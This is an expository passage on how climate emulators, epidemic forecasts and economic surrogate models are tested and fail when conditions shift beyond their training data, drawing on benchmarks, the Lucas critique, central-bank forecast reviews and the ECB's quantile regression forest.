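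Since there are no observations of the 2060s, researchers test an emulator by treating a simulator as the real world. In this *perfect-model test*, they train the emulator on some of the simulator's scenarios and compare its output with scenarios they held back. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) describes a typical case. The emulator learned from a pre-industrial run, a historical run, a scenario with strong emission cuts and one with very high emissions. The test used two scenarios with emissions between those extremes.

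In this test, the right answer is available for every place and year, and researchers can run the simulator again if they need more data. But the test measures only the gap between the emulator and the simulator, not the simulator's own error.

A good score also applies only to scenarios like the ones in the test. The paper describes its emulator as an interpolation algorithm that is not expected to have skill outside the training range. The emulator also received the simulator's global temperature for each month, so the test showed how well it distributes a known amount of warming across the map, but not whether it could predict that amount from emissions.

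### A straight line against deep learning

*Linear pattern scaling*, a method from 1990, makes a useful baseline for these tests. It fits two sets of straight lines:

global warming = a × cumulative CO₂ emissions + b

local change = cᵢ × global warming + dᵢ

where each grid cell i has its own cᵢ and dᵢ. Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, tried it on ClimateBench, a standard benchmark built from a Norwegian simulator. Emulators learn from six of the simulator's experiments and predict the climate of 2080–2100 in a scenario with intermediate emissions.

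The best deep learning entry was ClimaX, a network with 108 million parameters, compared with about 28,000 for pattern scaling. On maps of the average change, pattern scaling had the lower error for temperature (0.079 against 0.085 on the benchmark's scale), rainfall (1.87 against 2.19) and heavy rainfall (2.25 against 2.68). ClimaX was better on the difference between day and night temperatures, which depends strongly on aerosols, fine particles that pattern scaling leaves out. Each method did better on half of the benchmark's scores.

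The rainfall result is odd because rainfall doesn't respond linearly to warming. Lütjens and colleagues traced it to *internal variability*, the natural fluctuations that differ between simulator runs even with the same emissions. ClimateBench averages three runs per scenario. Averaging n independent runs divides the random part by √n, so three runs leave 58% of it and 50 runs leave 14%. A flexible network can fit the remaining fluctuations as if emissions had caused them, which a linear model is mostly too simple to do.

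To test this, the team used a German simulator with 50 runs per scenario. They trained pattern scaling and a smaller neural network on averages of n runs, and scored both against the average of all 50. For rainfall, pattern scaling was more accurate with three runs, the two were equally accurate with about six, and the network was more accurate with more than that. With all 50 runs, the network's error was about 5% lower. For temperature, pattern scaling was more accurate regardless of the number of training runs, and with all 50 its error was 0.10°C, compared with 0.14°C for the network.

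The network did better on rainfall with some sets of three runs, so the ClimateBench ranking might have been different with other runs of the same simulator. The network had an advantage because the team stopped training it when its error on the test data stopped falling, but a disadvantage because they did not tune its settings. Pattern scaling is known to be weak on local aerosol effects and on scenarios in which temperatures peak and then fall. Anything more complicated than pattern scaling would still be hard to justify for a city that needs only average temperatures under a conventional scenario.

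### Training on the past alone

ClimateBench lets emulators learn from simulated futures. In *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) instead trained ClimaX and two smaller networks, U-Net and ConvLSTM, only on simulations of 1850–2014. They then tested the models on 2015–2023 and on scenarios with low and very high emissions up to 2100. A *no-analog* climate is one outside the range of the historical data.

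Under very high emissions, ClimaX's error was 6–8% higher for temperature and 7–8% higher for rainfall than on held-out data from the training period. The two smaller networks' error was 3–5% lower for temperature and 4–7% higher for rainfall. ClimaX's accuracy fell the most, but it was still the most accurate of the three models.

These small changes offer little reassurance because all three networks were already poor. Even on the historical test data, their errors were between 0.8 and 1.1 on a scale where good emulators reach 0.2 to 0.3, and an inaccurate model has less accuracy to lose. The fall in temperature error under extreme warming probably means that most of the smaller networks' error had little to do with warming. The experiment is well designed and worth repeating with better-trained models.

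*No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) describes an easier check that needs no future scenarios. It covers 336 models of the small-scale processes inside a climate simulator. Each model was trained on one season in one region and tested on the others. Errors grew steadily as the test data differed more from the training data. The paper concludes that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to generalise beyond its training data. That conclusion is probably too broad, because some emulators have performed well on parts of a warmer climate.

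### Trends in the recent record

The observed climate has already warmed, which allows at least one test of emulators against observations. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator, ACE2* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) ran ACE2 and NeuralGCM 37 times each and compared their regional trends for 1981–2014 with ERA5. NeuralGCM, from Google, is a hybrid that computes large-scale air movements from physical equations and learns the rest. A model passed if the ERA5 trend fell within the middle 90% of the trends from its runs.

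Both models reproduced the Arctic's faster warming and simulated the tropical upper atmosphere better than a large set of physics-based models, which warm it too much. ACE2 did best on temperature trends at different heights in the middle latitudes, even though it has no physical equations for air movement. But both models underestimated the trend in extreme heat over the US Southwest and missed the drying there, possibly in part because neither represents soil moisture.

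A model trained on six-hour steps can produce realistic trends over 34 years, which was not obvious in advance. This result is weak evidence about the 2060s, as Rucker and colleagues stress. Both models received the observed sea temperatures, NeuralGCM's training data covered the whole period, and only ten of the 34 years were new to ACE2.

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter comparison of eight models from six groups. It required training on ERA5 up to 2014 and testing on 2015–2024, again with observed sea temperatures. NeuralGCM, ArchesWeather and DLESyM followed the extra warming of the test decade fairly well, although DLESyM's training data included the first 18 months of that decade. Nvidia's cBottle and a version of ACE2 fell short, as ACE2 had in the earlier comparison of winter temperatures.

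The project did not allow carbon dioxide as an input because its concentration rises so steadily that a network can tell the date from it and memorise when events such as major El Niños happened. Leaving it out does not stop memorisation altogether. Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, found that one emulator matched the timing of a regular reversal of winds high above the equator, but only during its training period.

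Baxter and colleagues found that the AIMIP models disagreed about warming trends two to six times as much as physics-based models did. Most of the AIMIP models correctly simulated a cooling stratosphere. That cooling comes mainly from carbon dioxide and ozone loss, but the emulators had no information about either. They had presumably learned that a warmer ocean goes with a colder stratosphere. That association would fail in a scenario where carbon dioxide falls while the ocean stays warm.

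### Warming the whole ocean by 2°C

Researchers can test for this kind of failure by imposing a change that never happened. In *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models to Uniform Sea Surface Temperature Warming*, Zhang and Merlis (2025) raised sea surface temperatures by 2°C everywhere and left carbon dioxide unchanged. They tested three models trained on ERA5: ACE2, NeuralGCM and cBottle. They ran each for ten years with normal sea surface temperatures and ten years with the warmer ones, then compared the differences with those in AM4, a US physics-based model. cBottle generates each moment's weather directly from the sea surface temperatures instead of stepping forward in time.

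| Model | Land warms more than sea | Tropical air warms most at height | Heavier extreme rain in the tropics, per °C | Warmer planet loses more energy to space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM4 (physics) | Yes | Yes | 4.6% | Yes |
| NeuralGCM (hybrid) | Yes | Yes | 3.8% | No data |
| cBottle (learned) | No | No | 4.5% | No |
| ACE2 (learned) | No, some land cools | No | 3.1% | Yes, but weakly |

The land result would matter most to the city. Land warms more than sea in essentially every physics-based model, for well-understood reasons. If the city relied on this version of ACE2, it might prepare for cooler summers even though the climate was warming.

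cBottle's energy balance is a more basic error. Its warmer planet gained energy overall, so the warming would run away if the ocean could respond. When Zhang and Merlis warmed only patches of the ocean, the response was stable. Patches of warm water occur in the training data during El Niño, whereas uniform warming does not.

The models did much better on rainfall. All of them produced roughly the expected 3% more global rainfall per degree, and ACE2 and NeuralGCM made wet regions wetter and dry regions drier in about the right places. Zhang and Merlis suggest that a model can learn the relationships it needs from the present range of temperatures: warmer air can hold more water vapour, and tropical rain increases sharply once a column of air holds about 50 mm of water. The forecasts for Dubai seem to have relied on similar storms elsewhere in much the same way.

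NeuralGCM's physical equations probably explain why it did best on temperature. But it had problems, including too much cooling in the stratosphere. On Nvidia processors it drifted and eventually broke down, so the team ran it on Google's chips instead. AM4's response to uniform warming is the output of one simulator, not an observation, although most such models share the land and upper-air responses in the table.

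### Separating carbon dioxide from ocean temperature

ACE2's failure over land may come more from its training data than from its design. Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained a version, ACE2-SOM, on output from SHiELD, a physics-based simulator, instead of on ERA5. They connected both ACE2-SOM and SHiELD to a simplified ocean that warms and cools but has no changing currents. ACE2-SOM learned from 40 simulated years at each of three carbon dioxide levels (roughly today's, double that and quadruple that). They then tested it in three other situations.

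At triple the present level of carbon dioxide, ACE2-SOM reproduced the simulator's climate well. Its error was 74% lower for surface temperature and 70% lower for rainfall than that of a coarser version of SHiELD, which uses about 25 times as much energy as ACE2-SOM. Land warmed more than the sea, and extreme rainfall increased by about the right amount.

When carbon dioxide rose by 2% a year for 70 years, ACE2-SOM's surface temperature and rainfall still followed the simulator's, but its stratospheric temperatures changed in sudden jumps instead of falling steadily. ACE2-SOM had apparently learned to match each range of carbon dioxide levels with a typical state.

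ACE2-SOM did worst in the test where CO2 quadrupled abruptly. In SHiELD, the lower atmosphere warms over years as the ocean warms. ACE2-SOM's atmosphere moved to its final state within about three months, gaining heat that had not entered from the ocean or from space. It did reach the correct final climate, so checking only the final climate would have missed the fault.

Quadrupling carbon dioxide overnight is unrealistic, but the experiment tests whether an emulator has separated the effect of the gas from that of a warmer ocean. In the training data, carbon dioxide and ocean temperature always rose together. Suppose land actually warms by 1.4°C for each degree of ocean warming, plus 0.1°C from the carbon dioxide that comes with it. The data contain only the total, 1.5°C, so an emulator that assigns −0.2°C to the ocean and 1.7°C to carbon dioxide fits them perfectly. If the ocean then warms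 by 2°C while carbon dioxide stays fixed, that emulator will predict that land cools by 0.4°C, when it should warm by 2.8°C.

Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, found this kind of confusion in an ACE2 model trained on simulated history. They gave it the real rise in ocean temperatures from 1980 to 2020 but held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level. The model warmed by only about 0.3°C, much less than the simulator did.

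The remedy was to run SHiELD in unnatural conditions. The ocean warmed by 1°C a year while carbon dioxide jumped every 30 days to a random level between a quarter and four times a central value. The training data combined 30 years of this simulation with 60 years of ordinary ones. The new emulator matched SHiELD's response to a 4°C warmer ocean with a typical error of 0.22°C, and it correctly reproduced the timing of the response to an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide. A version trained on 90 years of ordinary simulations did clearly worse on both.

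The team also tried forcing the emulator to conserve energy, which helped less than adding the random runs to the training data. The constraint helped somewhat when the training data were ordinary, but made little difference once the data included the random runs.

The new emulator takes carbon dioxide as its only greenhouse gas input, and it still needs to be given sea ice data. In one of four 1,000-year runs, its simulated climate shifted abruptly in year 506 and warmed by 1.6°C over about eight years for no physical reason. Training on runs with random carbon dioxide levels is also possible only with simulators, since nobody can rerun the real atmosphere. Developers therefore have to choose between real data with too little variety and simulated data that carry the simulator's errors.

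### Choosing the training scenarios

Emulators that take emissions as input have a similar problem. In standard scenarios, carbon dioxide, methane and other emissions tend to rise and fall together, because each scenario describes a plausible society. An emulator can score well by learning only their combined effect. It may then mislead a government that wants to know what happens if methane falls quickly and carbon dioxide does not.

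Womack, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation*, argue that this lack of variety limits how good an emulator can get, even with a better network. To find better training scenarios, they used a simple climate model that can calculate how a small change in any year's emissions affects the result. They trained an emulator on one emissions path, measured its error on a set of target scenarios, adjusted the path to reduce that error, and repeated this up to 1,000 times.

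One scenario designed this way trained a better emulator than six standard ones. With all the gases and particles active, the typical error across the target scenarios fell by about half. That figure overstates the improvement, because the search used those same targets. Scenarios outside the search provide better evidence. On a group with only carbon dioxide emissions, the new emulator had an R² of 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The best of the others scored −0.59.

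The team then ran two of the designed scenarios through a more detailed climate model that had not been used in the search. An emulator trained on the results had 33% less error than one trained on the six standard scenarios when both predicted a second group of conventional scenarios. The test covered only carbon dioxide.

Nobody has yet tried the method on a full-scale simulator, where it would save the most. Lütjens and colleagues estimate that five runs of a single 250-year scenario cost about $325,000 in cloud computing. The method might also work less well there, because the designed paths swing between removing 46 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and emitting 146 billion, and a full simulator may respond to such swings in ways that a simple model does not. The choice of targets also matters. When the team designed a scenario only for two idealised experiments, the emulator became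 several times worse on everything else.

### What large ensembles make possible

The best argument for climate emulators is that answering some questions takes far more simulated years than a simulator can supply. Suppose the city wants to know how often it will face a summer that has a 1% chance of occurring each year. A 50-year simulation has a 61% chance of containing no such summer. A 10,000-year simulation should contain about 100, enough to estimate the frequency to within about 10%. At the speeds that Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues report, simulating 10,000 years would take ACE2-SOM about a week and SHiELD almost two and a half years.

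An emulator saves energy only if it is run enough to offset the energy used to build it. Training ACE2-SOM used 280,000 watt-hours, and producing its 120 years of training data with SHiELD used about 990,000. ACE2-SOM then uses 11 watt-hours per simulated year, compared with 8,250 for SHiELD, so it breaks even after about 150 simulated years. That is long for a single projection but only a small fraction of the simulated years in a large ensemble.

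The newest versions are also more reliable over long runs. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reports that the model, given observed sea temperatures, reproduces the warming from 1940 to 2020 with a global error of 0.05°C. The model can run for 1,000 years without drifting when conditions repeat each year, and it produces extreme rainfall about as often as it should.

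More runs reduce the error from chance but not the emulator's bias. If a city's summer temperatures vary with a standard deviation of 1°C, and the emulator is 0.5°C too cool, a summer hot enough to have a 1% chance of occurring will appear to have a chance of about 0.24%. Ten thousand simulated years would give the city a precise estimate that is about a quarter of the true value.

The city could correct a steady cold bias if it knew how large the bias was, but errors in how long heat lasts are harder to correct afterwards. In *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, Gan Zhang (2026) found that emulators match the temperature extremes of the models they learned from but lose some of the land's memory in summer, so warm and cool spells don't last as long as they should. An ensemble from such an emulator could have the right number of hot days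 but too few of the long heatwaves that fill a city's cooling centres.

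## Epidemic and economic models when behaviour, policy and data change

The atmosphere follows the same physical laws now as in 1979, so what a weather model learns from old records mostly still holds. Epidemics and economies have few laws of that kind. Viruses mutate, people become more cautious and then less so, governments close and reopen schools, and health agencies change what they count as a case. Any of these can change how this week's data relate to next week's.

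When cases grow exponentially, a change in behaviour can quickly make a forecast wrong. Suppose a city reports 1,000 cases this week and cases have been rising by 30% a week. If that rate continues, the city will report 2,856 cases a week in four weeks. If people start to avoid each other and cases fall by 10% a week instead, it will report 656. A forecast that assumed continued growth would then be more than four times too high, even though its growth rate was correct when the forecaster made it.

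Epidemic and economic models also have far less data to learn from than weather models. AIFS first trained on 44 years of weather at six-hour intervals, or about 64,000 states of the atmosphere. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) reports that quarterly economic series rarely exceed a few hundred observations. When a new virus appears, there are no past observations of it to train on.

### Forecasts of COVID-19 cases

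The largest test of epidemic forecasts under these conditions comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly reported cases, which 24 teams made one to four weeks ahead between July 2020 and December 2021. These forecasts provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests, because 97% are for individual counties, neighbouring counties tend to surge together, and the 73 weeks included only a few waves.

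The teams had to beat a simple baseline, which uses last week's count as its median forecast for each of the next four weeks and bases its uncertainty on past changes in the counts. On the weighted interval score, only seven of 22 models beat it for states, and 11 did nationally.

The forecasts' stated uncertainty was a bigger problem. As cases rose in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals. In November 2020, this was true even of one-week-ahead state forecasts from the hub's ensemble, which was generally among the most reliable. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographical scale.

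A testing service that stocks enough kits for the top of the 95% interval should run short about one week in 40. During the waves it could have run short about every other week, because the teams generally forecast too few cases while cases were rising. They also forecast too many while cases were falling. The flat baseline beat most of them in both phases, which Lopez and colleagues attribute entirely to its wider intervals.

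The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021, after repeated periods of low coverage. In its last set, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every forecast horizon. One model, LNQ-ens1, had coverage of 90% or more at every scale, but its team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so its record doesn't include the two later surges.

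Only three of the 26 models in the evaluation assumed that social distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period. Of those three, only CU-select beat the baseline at both the state and national levels.

Forecasts of deaths were more reliable than forecasts of cases. Most teams beat the baseline, and the ensemble's intervals contained the outcome more often. Most people who will die of COVID-19 in the next two weeks have already caught it, and many of them are in the case counts that the models use. A forecast of cases depends much more on contacts that people haven't had yet. Forecasts of hospital admissions in France, which also used local case reports, did well too. The delay between infection and death makes deaths easier to forecast, but it also makes the forecasts less useful, because a wave is well under way by the time deaths rise. Lopez and colleagues still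 see some use for case forecasts, but only alongside other indicators.

### When the measurements change

A model can also fail because people change how they measure an epidemic. Suppose 1,000 people in a city catch a virus in one week and official counts include 40% of them, or 400 cases. A month later, 1,500 people catch it in a week, but many now test themselves at home and official counts include only 25%, or 375 cases. Reported cases have fallen even though weekly infections have risen by half.

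Home tests, laboratory capacity and changing definitions all affected US case counts. Lopez and colleagues repeated part of their analysis without the weeks whose counts states later revised, and then without obvious outliers, and got much the same results. Reporting glitches therefore don't explain the poor forecasts. But these checks would not detect a gradual fall in the share of infections that were officially counted.

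Google Flu Trends is the best-known earlier failure of this kind. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate levels of flu-like illness from searches, faster than official reports could. It largely missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and in the winter of 2012–13 its peak estimate was about twice the CDC's figure. The model was fitted to the relation between searches and illness in earlier years. That relation changed, probably because heavy news coverage of flu led healthy people to search for symptoms and because Google's changes to its search engine affected what people typed. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

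### Cases change behaviour, and behaviour changes later cases

When cases rise during an epidemic, people see fewer friends or wear masks, which slows transmission and lowers later case counts, and then they relax these precautions. This would happen even if nobody published a forecast, so it is a separate problem from forecasts that change the outcomes they predict.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *SL-BiLEM*, built an epidemic model around this loop. Its core is a standard epidemic simulator, but the speed at which the infection spreads is a product:

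transmission = basic rate × policy factor × media factor × compliance factor

Each factor has the form 1 − ρx, where x runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strict the policy is, how heavy the news coverage is or how cautious people are, and ρ is the largest reduction the factor can produce. A small neural network learns from case counts how caution responds to recent cases and to policy. The designers constrain the network so that caution can't fall when risk rises and must change smoothly from day to day.

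This structure lets the model estimate the effects of policies stricter than any in its data. Suppose each infected person would infect two others without any measures, and the strictest policy would reduce that by 60%. Mild official advice, with x = 0.3, lowers the number to 2 × (1 − 0.18) = 1.64, so the epidemic still grows. A lockdown with x = 0.9 lowers it to 2 × (1 − 0.54) = 0.92, so the epidemic shrinks. A model trained only on case counts under mild advice has no examples of a lockdown turning growth into decline. SL-BiLEM can estimate the 60% from mild policies and apply it to strict ones, but this works only if the effect of policy is linear in its strictness.

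Wang and colleagues tested this with training data in which strictness never exceeded 0.3 and test data in which a lockdown of 0.9 began on day 21. Compared with ordinary conditions, SL-BiLEM's error rose by 53%, while that of a purely data-driven neural network rose by 1,142%. These percentages exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the neural network had the lowest error of all the models in ordinary conditions. But SL-BiLEM would still be more accurate during the lockdown unless its ordinary error was more than eight times the network's.

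Much of the advantage probably comes from including the policy at all. A standard epidemic model with no learned behaviour and a simple drop in transmission at the time of the intervention got only 120% worse.

The evidence from real outbreaks is limited. Two of the three datasets, from a cruise ship and a boarding school, cover only 14 days each. On the third, from schools in Illinois, a simpler model in which people react once cases pass a threshold did slightly better than SL-BiLEM. People's response to risk also seems to have changed over time in the Illinois data. When Wang and colleagues fitted the response to one period and applied it to a nearby one, the error was 20% higher than with a response fitted to the new period. For a more distant period, it was 58% higher. Pandemic fatigue would have this effect, because the same number of cases would frighten people less later on.

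### The Lucas critique

In "Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique" (1976), Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated from past data can stop holding when policy changes, because people adjust their behaviour to the new policy.

For example, imagine an economy in which

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in percent. Inflation lowers unemployment here only when it takes people by surprise. For decades the central bank has aimed for 2% inflation and has missed randomly in both directions, so everyone expects 2%. An economist who plots the data will find a perfect straight line:

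unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

Any sufficiently flexible network would fit the same line and pass every test on held-out data from those decades. The central bank then accepts 6% inflation to bring unemployment down to 3%. This works only while the inflation surprises people. Once they expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5% and inflation stays at 6%.

The first equation held throughout, but the second held only while expected inflation stayed at 2%. More data from the same decades would not have revealed this dependence. The economist can add expected inflation as an input, but it barely varied under the old policy, so the data contain little information about its effect. A climate emulator has a similar problem when carbon dioxide and ocean temperature always rise together in its training data.

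Something like this happened in the 1970s. Policymakers had believed they could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation, but after the oil shocks both were high. Lucas proposed modelling how people make decisions and then working out how they would respond to a new policy. Central banks now use many *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) models, which follow this approach. A common type is the *New Keynesian* model, in which prices adjust slowly and the central bank sets interest rates by a rule.

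### Can a transformer escape the critique?

Lucas criticised simple, mostly linear models. A *transformer*, the type of network behind chat assistants, might learn enough about how an economy works to predict what happens under a new policy. *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, by the economics bloggers arpitrage and Imas, tested this on data from a simulated New Keynesian economy, where the correct prediction is available for any policy.

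The transformer first forecast output, inflation and interest rates over 50 periods, for settings of the economy that it had not seen in training. Its forecasts were almost identical to the true values, except that they slightly underestimated the largest swings. The second test simulated a single shock, such as an unexpected change in interest rates, under a policy that was also new to the transformer. It generally got the initial direction and rough size of the effects right, but their path over time was poor, with too much oscillation and some effects that changed sign when they should not have. A linear model of the kind Lucas criticised had about ten times the transformer's squared error in forecasting and greatly overestimated the effects of shocks.

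The transformer had a large advantage, however, because its inputs included the economy's true parameters and the shocks themselves, which no central bank has. After readers pointed this out, arpitrage and Imas trained another transformer on the observable variables alone, and it had a much lower error than a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy data. This comparison is fairer, but it concerns forecasting rather than the effect of a new policy. arpitrage and Imas conclude that transformers weaken the critique but do not eliminate it.

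A New Keynesian economy may also have been an easy case. In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) trained several kinds of model on simulated economies under one policy rule and tested them under another. The table shows errors relative to the normal variation in each economy. In each cell, the first figure is for models trained only under the original rule, and the second is for models trained on an equally large dataset that also included rare shocks and other policy rules.

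| Simulated economy | Change in policy | Linear model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple economy without money | Higher and more persistent government spending | 0.69 → 0.02 | 2.91 → 0.30 |
| New Keynesian | Central bank reacts twice as strongly to inflation | 0.21 → 0.06 | 0.19 → 0.14 |
| Two countries | Central banks also react to the exchange rate | 0.27 → 0.07 | 0.18 → 0.18 |
| ECB's New Area-Wide Model (230 variables) | Euro area central bank reacts twice as strongly to inflation | 0.17 → 0.03 | 0.16 → 0.25 |

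Under familiar conditions, the errors were mostly below 0.1. The transformer failed badly in the first economy because the new spending rule moved the economy to states missing from its training data. A central bank that fights inflation harder keeps the New Keynesian economy closer to its average, where the transformer had plenty of training examples. In three other economies, where new policies such as more generous unemployment benefits also led to unfamiliar states, errors ranged from 3.3 to 18.9.

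Training on a wider range of policies helped most where the failure was worst. Developers of climate emulators had similar success training on simulations in which carbon dioxide jumped at random. But the new policies in Xu's test lay within the range of the wider training data. As Xu says explicitly, the improvement therefore shows that a simulator can supply useful training data, not that the networks learned to extrapolate. The models also received the next period's shocks as inputs, which makes the task much easier than real forecasting.

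*Learning the Macroeconomic Language* trains a transformer on a mixture of actual data and millions of simulated economic histories to forecast the real economy. The transformer can reproduce the simulator's mistakes about how people respond to policy, just as weather models trained on simulated storms can reproduce their simulators' mistakes.

### The Bank of England after the inflation surge

Central banks that followed Lucas's advice still had trouble when inflation surged in 2021. The Bank of England builds its medium-term forecasts around a DSGE model called COMPASS, and also uses other models and considerable human judgement. Its record shows how hard the problem is for any forecaster, but forecasts made this way are not evidence about surrogate models.

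Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting at the Bank's request. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) compares the Bank's one-year-ahead inflation forecasts with those of outside forecasters. The typical errors (RMSE) are in percentage points.

| Period | Bank of England | Average outside forecast |
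|---|---|---|
| 2015–19 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Early 2020 to early 2021 | 1.02 | 1.25 |
| Mid-2021 to autumn 2023 | 4.60 | 4.67 |

The two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.97, so a policymaker who consulted outside forecasters would have received much the same forecast. Five other central banks had errors between 3.07 and 5.01 in the last period. Bernanke concluded that unusually large errors were probably inevitable, given the pandemic, disrupted supply chains and the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine.

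Bernanke was more critical of how the Bank made its forecasts. Some of the software was out of date, staff had too little time to maintain the models, and COMPASS had significant shortcomings. Staff also made each forecast by slightly adjusting the previous one, and used judgement to cover up problems with the models. He warned that these habits could make the Bank slower to recognise a structural change in the economy. He recommended making more use of alternative scenarios, and using models that don't assume people's long-term inflation expectations will remain stable.

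The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) separates the inflation surge of 2022 from the period after it. Inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the forecasts from mid-2021. Energy prices account for about half of that error and other global factors for most of the rest. Even a model that perfectly captured how energy prices affect inflation would have missed the surge, because it would have needed to forecast a war. But after 2022, the Bank's forecasts for inflation and wages were repeatedly too low, and the shocks don't fully explain why. The Bank thinks firms and workers may have changed how they set prices and wages, which would make older data misleading.

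The Bank also found that none of the alternatives it tried, including simple statistical models and COMPASS without human judgement, would have beaten its published forecasts over the past decade. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion.

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, accept that unpredictable shocks explain some of the Bank's forecast failure but argue that it also reacted too slowly. They point to a run of one-step-ahead errors, all in the same direction and growing, from which a forecaster could have estimated the new trend. Year-ahead errors would be weaker evidence, because year-ahead forecasts made in successive quarters cover overlapping periods, so a single shock can produce several misses in a row without any lasting change. A good forecaster's one-step errors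 should not form long runs. However, a model that reacts to every short run will also respond to noise.

### The ECB's quantile regression forest

The European Central Bank's machine-learning model of inflation is an example of a surrogate model that informs policy. Arce, Klieber and colleagues (2026) say in *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* that it has been part of the bank's toolkit for preparing monetary policy since the end of 2022. It uses 60 indicators of inflation expectations, costs, economic activity and financial conditions.

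The ECB's other forecasting models are mostly linear. According to the ECB, nonlinear models are also useful because firms may change their prices much faster, and by proportionately more, after a large shock than after a small one.

Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes describe the model, a *quantile regression forest*, in *Density forecasts of inflation*. A *regression tree* repeatedly splits past months into groups according to their indicators, for example into months with high and low wage growth. Each final group, or *leaf*, has at least ten data points. To make a forecast, the tree finds the leaf that matches today's indicators and uses the inflation that followed those past months. The forest combines 500 such trees. Each tree is fitted to a different random sample of the data and can use only a random third of the variables at each split, so the trees don't all make the same mistakes.

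#### A check on the staff projection

ECB staff use the forest to help produce the short-term inflation forecast and to judge the risks around the official projection. The forest gives a range from the 16th to the 84th percentile, which should contain the outcome about 68% of the time. If the official projection lies near the bottom of the range or below it, this is a sign that inflation could well turn out higher.

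Arce and colleagues compare the forest's range with the official projections for core inflation, which excludes energy and food, in 2025. For the second and fourth quarters, the range lay mostly or entirely above the official projections, and inflation was 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. When the projection was closer to the middle of the range, it was also closer to the outcome. The forest also helped identify wages and firms' selling-price expectations as the main drivers of changes to the core inflation projections that year.

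This record is good but short. If the official projections were equally likely to be too high or too low, both warnings would be correct by luck 25% of the time. The staff also update the forest several times a quarter and the projections only once, so some of the forest's forecasts used newer data. Two of the blog post's four authors helped develop the model.

Over a longer period, the two decades to the end of 2022, Lenza and colleagues found the forest only about as accurate as a combination of 500 linear models, slightly better for core inflation and slightly worse for overall inflation at longer ranges. It did worse than the linear models around the 2008 financial crisis and better in the years of low inflation before the pandemic. Both had difficulty forecasting the recent surge in inflation. In a later version of the paper, Lenza and colleagues add that a forest trained on French data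 takes longer to react to sharp changes.

#### Why the forest has a ceiling

Learned weather models behaved as if they had a soft cap near past extremes. A quantile regression forest has a hard one. Its forecast is a weighted collection of past outcomes:

P(inflation ≤ y) = Σ wᵢ × [1 if yᵢ ≤ y, otherwise 0]

Here yᵢ is the inflation that followed past month i, and wᵢ is that month's weight, which depends on how often it shares a leaf with today's conditions. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Once y reaches the highest outcome in the training data, the formula gives a probability of 1, so no predicted quantile can exceed that outcome. If wages and energy prices both doubled, the forest would base its forecast on the inflation that followed the most similar months in its records.

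A single record month doesn't raise the forecast much either. The top of the ECB's range is the 84th percentile, so at least 16% of the weight must lie at or above it. With at least ten data points in a leaf, one month usually has no more than about a tenth of the weight. The top of the range can therefore reach a new level only after two or more months of similar inflation have entered the data.

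How much this matters depends on what the forest predicts. Lenza and colleagues train it on the annualised growth of prices P over the forecast period of h months, where h is 3, 6, 9 or 12:

(12/h) × [ln P(now) − ln P(h months ago)]

Annual inflation compares prices with those a year earlier, so in a three-month forecast, nine of the twelve months have already happened. Suppose prices have risen by 7% over those nine months, and the highest three-month growth in the training data is 8% at an annual rate, or 2% over the three months. The forest can then forecast annual inflation of up to about 9%, even if that would be a record. In a twelve-month forecast, none of the months have happened yet, so the forest cannot forecast annual inflation above the highest rate in its training data. Overall euro area inflation in 2022 was higher than anything in the sample, which began in 1991, so the quantiles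 of a twelve-month forecast made in mid-2021 could not have reached it.

The errors fit this pattern. Six months ahead, the forest's typical error for overall inflation was 0.92 percentage points, against 0.94 for the official projections, but twelve months ahead the forest's error was 1.97, against 1.65. The ceiling is probably not the only reason the forest did worse at twelve months, since the official forecasters could also take account of news such as planned tax changes and the invasion of Ukraine.

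To score the forecasts, Lenza and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the forest's quantiles. The curve's tails can extend past the ceiling, which allows some probability of record inflation, but that probability depends on the shape of the curve and not on data from inflation at that level.

The ceiling also prevents the forest from making the wild errors that transformers made in Xu's unfamiliar economies. This makes it fairly safe in ordinary times, and core inflation in 2025 was well within its past range. In another record surge, however, a correct official projection could lie above the forest's entire range. Someone reading the forest in the usual way would then conclude that inflation was likely to be lower than projected, when the forest's range was lower only because its training data contained nothing higher.

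## When decisions based on the model make it wrong

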